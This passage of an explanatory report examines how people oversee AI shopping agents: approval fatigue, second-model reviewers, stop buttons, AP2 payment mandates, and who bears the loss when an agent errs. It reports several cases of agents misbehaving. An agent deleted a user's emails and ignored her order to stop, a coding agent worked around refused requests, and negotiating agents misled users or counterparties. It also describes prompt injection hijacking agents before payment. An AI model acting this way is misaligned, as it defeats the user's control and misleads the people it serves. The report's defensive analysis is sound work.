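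Of the findings from programming, the one about fatigue probably applies least to shopping. A coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, while Ruth buys something perhaps once a week, and "pay $145" is easier to understand than a line of code. She would tire just as quickly if her agent asked about every click. But programmers usually know their work well, while Ruth may know little about shoes. She also can't recover a missed sale the way programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file.

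Automation bias probably applies better here than fatigue does. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, all in plain language, and many still approved a lounge pass that nobody had asked for. The session was so short that fatigue is unlikely to be the main cause. Participants might have been stricter with their own money.

Salerno and colleagues conclude from this fatigue that a product shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. An agent that learned Ruth's limits from her answers would also learn from the hasty ones.

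### Letting a second model check

Automated review is meant to save people's attention for the cases that need it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model checks risky actions in two steps. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about those actions more carefully. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it.

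Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases of overreach.

Suppose a reviewer with the same error rates checks 1,000 actions by a shopping agent, ten of which are overreach. It would catch about eight of the ten, miss about two, and wrongly flag about four acceptable actions. If it passed every flagged action to Ruth, she would have about 12 questions to answer instead of 1,000, and most would concern a real problem.

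With only 52 cases, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the tests covered programming, not shopping. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A similar reviewer for shopping agents could make the same mistake by treating "get me ready for my walking holiday" as permission to buy a rucksack.

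A good reviewer also achieves little if the person it consults approves everything. In Yan's experiment, the reviewer referred every unrequested action to people, who approved 46% of them. It may be better to refuse clear overreach outright. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way, and it involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

But an agent that looks for another way may find one that the user would also have refused. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within his limits. The researchers recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. For Ruth, that could mean one button for "not this pair" and another for "nothing without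 free returns".

### Watching live, with a stop button

Watching an agent live takes constant attention, though it seems to offer the most control. People watching OpenAI's Operator tended to look only where the agent was looking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work. The figure shows that people are willing to step in, but not how often they do so in time.

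*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on the live web with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often when supervision centred on a plan, but plan-based supervision did less to help people correct such actions once they were under way. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could tell that a decision was needed. For example, a shopper may not stop an agent from adding a warranty if that step looks the same as choosing a size.

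A clearer record of the agent's steps may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final judgements more accurate.

Another option is to pause the agent at chosen points. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that current systems usually ask for confirmation at the end. Its 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way, according to Salerno and colleagues, because an early error can spoil everything that follows. If the agent has misread "wide" as a colour name, Ruth would rather find out when she sees the shortlist than at checkout.

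A reliable stop button has to cut off the agent's access to the browser or the card, because the agent can ignore a chat message telling it to stop. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, which people lose when a machine does the work for them. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As the machine takes over more of the job, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when something goes wrong.

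The paper also describes a feedback loop. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. Tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training rewards agents for writing confident summaries, which make supervision harder. A shopping agent could learn that buyers approve purchases more quickly when it leaves out the return terms.

To counter this, Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction. People could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single suggestion. The agent could present related actions together, so that the user judges the whole order at once. Planted errors could test whether people are still paying attention.

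The authors answer three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
- Better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but tired people don't read them, and an explanation can itself increase misplaced trust.
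- Well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if those preferences come from careless supervisors.

This position paper relies on evidence from people who use automated systems for long stretches, such as professional programmers. A person who approves one purchase a week is unlikely to wear out her judgement that way. She could lose her feel for prices if she never shops, but she will still notice if the shoes her agent bought hurt her feet. Several proposed remedies, such as shifts and rotating duties, suit employers better than households. The feedback loop is the more serious worry for consumers, because one provider could train its models on careless approvals from millions of people.

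Graduated autonomy is one way to demand less of people's attention. People supervise the agent closely at first and give it more freedom as it proves reliable, but they still approve risky or irreversible actions. This helps because nobody can check every step of a long task, and attention spent on trivial steps isn't available for important ones. It also lets people give an agent some freedom without having to trust a new product fully from the start.

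It is hard to decide what counts as proof that an agent is ready for more freedom. A long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so the decision should depend on results, such as orders that matched the request and that Ruth kept. Those results should justify more freedom only for the same kind of purchase, and an agent running on a new version of the model should lose at least some of that freedom until it produces good results again.

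### A confirmation screen for the shoes

Many approval requests give people almost no information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users guessing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colour showing how hard the action is to undo, the agent's reasons, and a choice to approve, reject or modify, but it doesn't test these elements.

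Suppose Ruth asked for walking shoes under $150 with a wide toe and free returns. The table lists what a fuller screen might show her and how much support each part has.

| Part of the screen | What Ruth reads | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | "Pay $145: shoes $128, delivery $7, tax $10" | Yan tested plain descriptions with amounts, and people still approved many unrequested actions |
| Changed since your request | "You asked for free returns. This shop charges $8." | Untested |
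| Missing evidence | "The listing doesn't give the toe width. Three reviewers call it narrow." | Shimizu and colleagues tested a checker that could supply this, but not its effect on people |
| Alternatives | "A pair with a confirmed wide toe and free returns costs $139 in total. Or buy nothing." | Mitchell and colleagues propose offering alternatives |
| Return terms | "30 days, unworn, $8 postage" | Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible |
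| Veto period | "If you approve, you can cancel free of charge until 6 p.m. tomorrow." | In use at Amazon for automatic purchases |
| No answer | "If you don't reply, I won't buy anything." | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes pausing |

With this screen, Ruth would probably choose the $139 pair, which an "Allow this purchase?" button would never have shown her.

The line about changes seems the most worth testing. Yan's participants saw "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", but the screen didn't show that the user hadn't asked for it, so they had to remember the original request and compare the two themselves. Software could fill in this line by comparing the order with the stored request. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, since agents in the negotiation experiments sometimes misreported the terms to their users.

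A long screen again gives people too much to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skimped on reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. The screen should therefore show a warning only when there is something to warn about. One line would be enough for Ruth's usual coffee at the usual price.

### Time to change your mind

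A veto period lets a purchase go ahead unless the user objects in time. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel reversible actions, or a chance to undo them afterwards. The study didn't test either option.

Amazon gives customers a longer period, 24 hours, to cancel an automatic purchase before it ships, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*. An instruction to buy stays active for six months unless the customer cancels it, Chain Store Age reports, so Amazon could place the order long after Ruth had forgotten about it or bought the item elsewhere, and the notification might be her first reminder.

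The main weakness of a veto period is that the agent treats silence as approval. Suppose Ruth would catch 80% of errors when she looks at an order, but reads only 70% of her notifications in time. Requiring her approval beforehand would stop 80% of the errors, while a veto period would stop 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. That may be good enough for coffee, but the agent should wait for her approval before buying a $145 final-sale item.

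A veto period suits buying from a shop better than selling to a person. If Ruth's agent accepted Tom's offer for the bicycle and gave her a day to cancel, Tom wouldn't know until the day was over whether the sale would go through. It would be fairer for the agent to ask Ruth before accepting.

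## Paying, keeping a record and putting mistakes right

Once Ruth has approved a pair of shoes, or told her agent to choose without her, the agent has to pay. The crudest way is to type her card number into the shop's checkout page, as she would. The shop and the bank see an ordinary purchase, and if the agent bought the wrong thing, neither has a record of what she told it to do.

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply that evidence. It launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, is taking over work on the standard. AP2 relies on payment mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It splits this record into a "checkout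 mandate" for the goods and a "payment mandate", in a narrower sense, for the money.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose Ruth likes two pairs, but both cost too much. She tells her agent to buy either one if the total falls to $150 or less this week. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes what happens next.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits for a purchase that doesn't exist yet. The checkout mandate lists the two pairs, a quantity of one and the shops the agent may use. The payment mandate gives the $150 maximum, the shops it may pay, her card and the dates.
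2. Ruth reads these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software instead of a language model. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They name the agent's digital key, so no other program can use them.
3. One pair drops to $139, and the agent puts it in a basket. The shop signs the basket, which contains the item and the price and can include the return policy.
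4. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key. Both include a hash, a short code computed from the signed basket. If anyone changed the price by a cent, the code would no longer match.
5. The company that holds Ruth's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her limits and releases a token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the code matches its current basket and that the item and the shop are on Ruth's lists. It then asks for the money.
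7. The payment processor checks the payment mandate again and signs a receipt for the payment. The shop signs another for the order.

If Ruth is there when the agent reaches the checkout, she signs the finished basket herself. According to the documentation, an ordinary checkout page would often work just as well in that case.

This design's strength is that it doesn't rely on the agent to stay within its limits. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and has ordinary code check the limits. Even if a malicious web page took over Ruth's agent, it couldn't make the agent spend $400 or pay an unlisted shop, provided the other parties did their checks. In the experiments on bargaining and shopping, by contrast, the limits were often just sentences in a prompt.

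The protection against buying twice is weaker. The agent's own software must wait for a signed rejection before it tries a second basket under the same mandate. The wallet and the processor may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A hijacked agent might therefore buy both pairs.

The protocol's documentation is also inconsistent about how to write amounts. It defines a maximum as a whole number of cents, so $200 becomes 20000, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company read the field as cents and another read it as dollars, they would disagree about Ruth's limit by a factor of 100. Version 0.2 is still early, and this should be easy to fix.

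AP2's standard limits are more of a problem for shoes, because they cover shops, products, amounts, cards, dates and repeat purchases, but not "wide toe" or "free returns". Developers can add new kinds of limit, but a shop that doesn't recognise one has to treat it as unmet. For now, the agent must turn Ruth's wishes into a list of product numbers before she signs. If it lists a narrow pair by mistake and she signs, every later check will still succeed.

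### What the signatures prove

If the shoes pinch and Ruth complains, the two mandates and the two receipts can serve as evidence. The table lists what someone judging the dispute might want to know.

| Question | Evidence in the AP2 record |
|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to spend up to $150 at this shop? | The signed open mandates |
| Did the shop offer this pair for $139? | The basket signed by the shop |
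| Did the agent stay within the limits? | A comparison of the open and closed mandates |
| Did Ruth understand what she approved? | None, only that someone approved it |
| Had she asked for a wide toe? | None, unless someone kept her original request |
| Did the agent pass over a better pair? | None |
| Did the right shoes arrive? | None |

UCP is another protocol that can carry these records. *AP2 Mandates*, part of its documentation, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds, but neither mandate protects Ruth if the shoes don't suit her.

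Even the first row needs a qualification, because AP2 allows two ways of signing. Ruth can sign with a credential issued by an outside body, such as her bank, or the agent's provider can sign with its own key after she consents on its screen. In the second case, the signature proves only that the provider vouches for her approval. That may satisfy a shop, but it is poor evidence in a dispute between Ruth and the provider.

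A signature can also be genuine even though the agent was manipulated into its choice. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) cites a security test of AP2 in which prompt injection influenced the agent before the signing stage, so the cryptography protected the wrong purchase. The paper adds that the protocol doesn't establish whether the product that arrives is the one shown on the page.

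A mandate can also be out of date. Ruth's permission may still be valid after the shop has changed its return policy, so Sfiris argues that shops need to recheck the facts just before they act. He tested software that does this in seven simulated cases where the price, stock level, policy or another condition changed after approval, and it stopped the old decision every time. When he removed individual safeguards, the failures he had predicted appeared. Because he tested his own software on made-up data, the results show that the method can work, but not how often real shops act on stale information.

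The agent and the shop can both supply the checkout mandate, while the agent, the wallet, the card network and the processor can supply the payment mandate. Because several parties hold copies, it is hard for one company to alter the record. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how a customer retrieves them. Ruth would be wise to save her own instructions and a copy of the product page, since the mandates contain neither.

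Most agent orders don't yet leave this kind of record anyway, because they still go through shops' ordinary web pages.

### Other protocols

AP2 covers only permission and payment. Other schemes cover different parts of the purchase, and a shop may use several of them together.

| Scheme | Main job | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Proves the agent's authority to buy and pay | Whether the offer is still valid and the item suitable |
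| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Lets an agent create, update, complete or cancel a checkout while the shop keeps its own payment system | Whether product information and policies are correct |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Helps agents find out what a shop can do and buy from it, with AP2 mandates as an optional extension | The shop's own rules about what it will sell and when |
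| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Lets a shop recognise an approved agent by its signed requests | Whether the agent chose well |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Gives a registered agent a token in place of the card number | Whether the agent chose well |

None of the five determines who loses money when an agent makes a mistake. AP2 is meant to give card networks evidence for deciding this, but the outcome depends on card rules and the law.

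### Whose act is it?

An AI agent can't own money or be sued, so the law has to attribute its acts to someone. In the United States, under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. So Ruth can't get out of a purchase just by saying she never saw it.

The Act dates from 1999, when an electronic agent was a program that followed fixed rules. Section 10, on mistakes, protects a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If Tom types 600 instead of 60 while haggling with Ruth's agent and gets no chance to correct it, he may be able to cancel. The section doesn't help Ruth if her own agent makes the same mistake.

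The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations template for national laws, deals with surprises more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other side can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. Suppose Ruth's agent is supposed to accept $200 for the bicycle but writes "$20". Tom would have trouble holding her to that price. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

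Without such a rule, the outcome can depend on what people knew and when they knew it. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court refused in 2020 to treat the trades as void for mistake. It considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, and found that he hadn't been aware of any mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules better than a language model, whose developers can't foresee individual deals.

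Firms have had less success in denying responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the man about C$650 in damages.

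The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's chatbot rather than a consumer's agent. Still, Ruth would be unwise to expect better treatment than the company got. If her agent told Tom that the gears had just been serviced, and they hadn't, he would have a good argument that she is responsible for the statement. She might not know her agent had made it, since agents in the negotiation experiments sometimes misled the other side in messages that their users couldn't see.

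### Who bears the loss

The three most likely mistakes lead to different results. The table assumes that Ruth buys from a business and pays by credit card. It gives the usual position, since no court in any of the three places has settled how these rules apply to AI agents.

| Mistake | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, within the limits | Ruth, unless the shop accepts returns | Mostly the shop, if she sends the item back in time | As in the EU |
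| Limits exceeded | Often Ruth, if the shop couldn't know her limits | The shop if she returns the item, or the bank if she never consented to the payment | As in the EU |
| Deception by the seller | The seller, or sometimes the card issuer | The seller, with a card chargeback as a fallback | The seller, or the card issuer for many items over £100 |

In the first case, the agent buys the wrong item, a narrow pair of shoes for $139. The listing was accurate and the price was within the limit, so the shop and the bank have done nothing wrong. US federal law gives no general right to return something bought online. If the sale was final, Ruth loses whatever she can't recover by reselling the shoes.

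In the EU and the UK she could cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She would normally pay the return postage, and the shop could deduct something from the refund if she had worn the shoes outdoors. She would lose perhaps $8 instead of $139. This right predates AI agents, but it suits their mistakes well because nobody has to prove who misunderstood whom. Made-to-order goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates are among the exceptions, so an agent should be more careful with those even in Europe.

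Ruth is in a stronger position if the problem is with the shoes themselves. In all three places, goods generally have to match their description. They may also have to suit a particular purpose that the buyer told the seller about, although the US and EU rules add conditions about the buyer's reliance or the seller's acceptance. So if Ruth needs shoes for a broad foot, her agent should tell the shop in writing before it buys. The message reveals little about her budget and may later help her get her money back.

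When an agent exceeds a spending limit, the sale and the payment raise separate questions. Suppose Ruth's agent spends $190 after she told it to stop at $150. If she mentioned the limit only in a private chat with the agent, the shop couldn't have known about it, and a court would probably hold her to the sale, as it often would if a human assistant had overspent with her apparent approval. She has a much better case if the limit was in a mandate that the shop or the processor should have checked.

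US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, unless whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. The debit card rules generally don't protect a customer against payments made by someone she gave her card or code to, until she tells the bank to stop them. Both rules were written for people. A court could decide that an AI agent isn't a "person" with authority, but it could equally treat the agent's purchase as Ruth's own act, and then she still wouldn't get a refund.

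In the EU and the UK, a bank must normally refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the customer didn't consent to it. Consent depends on what she agreed with the bank, and the bank can't always prove consent just by showing that someone used her login. A signed mandate for $150 would be strong evidence that she hadn't consented to $190, so here the record protects her at least as much as it protects the shop.

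When a seller lies, the law is on Ruth's side, but the seller may be impossible to find. US credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, usually within 60 days of the statement. A narrower rule covers complaints about the quality of goods they have accepted. It generally applies to purchases over $50 made in the customer's state or within 100 miles of home, and it is often unclear where an online sale took place.

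In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card issuer jointly liable with the seller for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. This protection depends on a direct link between the customer, the card issuer and the seller. A company that takes the customer's money and pays the shop itself can break that link, so Ruth is safer with a system that pays the shop straight from her card than with one in which the agent's provider buys the shoes and bills her afterwards. EU law has no equally broad rule, so customers there rely more on chargebacks, which card networks run under their own rules.

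The law is also unsettled on whether a seller has deceived Ruth if only her agent read the lie. A misrepresentation claim usually requires that someone relied on the statement. If the signed basket describes the shoes, it is safer to argue that they don't match that description.

Tom has much less protection than Ruth, because he is buying from a private person. The 14-day right to cancel and many of the rules on quality apply only to sales by businesses. If the gears slip, his best hope is to show that Ruth's agent said something false in its messages, so he should keep them.

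### May the agent enter the shop?

A valid mandate doesn't help if the shop refuses to deal with the agent. The leading case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon had a promising precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2016 that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures, even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. The court treated Power Ventures' continued use of Facebook after a warning letter as unauthorised access. In March 2026 the district court accepted Amazon's argument and issued the temporary ban mentioned earlier.

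The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to the company's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges concluded the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. They added that a ban would impair consumer choice, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

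Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is a real but limited victory for agents that users choose themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented. An agent that runs entirely on its provider's computers, with no browser on the user's side, might get a different result. The ruling also concerned a temporary ban, so the case went back to the district court. A shop that can't bring a hacking claim over an agent may still be able to block it.

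Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complains that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law, and accused the company of misleading the appeals court.

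The change of strategy matters to users. Amazon tells Muse users in its notice that the agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit held that it is the user who enters the shop, so the user may also be responsible for breaking its rules. Ruth is unlikely to face a lawsuit over a pair of shoes, but she could plausibly lose her account, along with her order history and any store credit.

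Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a fair argument for making agents identify themselves, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can check what it is authorised to do and look out for fraud. It is a weaker argument for letting a very large marketplace refuse every outside agent, because that also keeps out an agent that would have found the shoes for less elsewhere. Identification also makes refusal easier, and Muse would have been simpler to block if it had identified itself.

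### What regulators have said so far

The guidance from 2025 and 2026 is mostly for businesses that deploy agents, not people who use them. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. This is close to the result in *Moffatt*. The CMA's guidance would help Ruth if a shop's agent misled her, but it doesn't cover a purchase that her own agent got wrong.

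The UK's data protection regulator published its early views on agents in January 2026 and likewise holds organisations responsible for the personal data their agents handle. That month Singapore published a voluntary governance framework under which organisations should limit what agents can do and keep people accountable for them.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues come closer to the problem of two agents that belong to different people. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. They warn that some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach. An online purchase can fall into any of these groups, depending on whether the shop supplies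 the agent, admits it under a shared protocol or encounters it on the open web. However, the report is aimed at organisations and doesn't directly analyse sales between two consumers' agents, such as Ruth's and a bicycle buyer's. It makes no policy recommendations.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. However, a new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would help Ruth if an agent's mistake destroyed her files, but not if the agent bought her shoes that were too tight.

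### Where the loss should fall

The case for making users pay is that they benefit, know what they want and choose the limits. If Ruth could pass the bill for every disappointing purchase to someone else, she would have little reason to give clear instructions, and sellers could never be sure that a sale was final. Making her pay works tolerably for small errors of taste but badly for faults that she can't see or prevent. Her provider's terms of service may make her pay for those too, as far as consumer law permits.

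Providers are better placed to reduce such faults. Suppose a provider's agent places a million orders a year, 2% of them go wrong, and each mistake costs the user $20. Together the users lose $400,000 a year, but that averages only 40 cents per order, so hardly any of them will complain or switch. An improvement that cost $100,000 and halved the errors would save them $200,000 a year. A provider that had to refund its users would pay for the improvement at once, but one that bears none of the loss might not.

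The objection is that a provider can't easily tell a faulty purchase from a change of mind. If it had to compensate everyone who disliked their shoes, it would raise its fees or make the agent ask about everything. A provider that offers its agent for free might withdraw it. Liability would work better if it covered only breaches of recorded instructions, such as a price limit or "no final sales". That would require keeping Ruth's original request along with the mandate, which AP2 doesn't currently do.

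It makes sense for merchants to pay when a listing is false or when they accept an order that a mandate plainly forbids. They write the listings, set the return terms and profit from the sale, and they already cover the cost of many disputed card payments. But a shoe shop can't know that Ruth's last pair pinched unless someone tells it. Making shops pay for every misunderstanding by an agent would give them another reason to keep agents out, and small shops would struggle most with the cost.

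On balance, each loss should fall on the party that could most easily have checked the thing that went wrong. The seller can check its own description, the wallet and the processor can check the spending limit, and the provider can check whether its agent followed a recorded instruction. Ruth would keep the risk that she doesn't like the shoes. That risk is bearable where she can return them for $8, but much less so where every sale may be final. For ordinary shopping, a US right to return online purchases might therefore help people who use agents more than any new law about AI would, and courts wouldn't have to work out how the agent made its decision.
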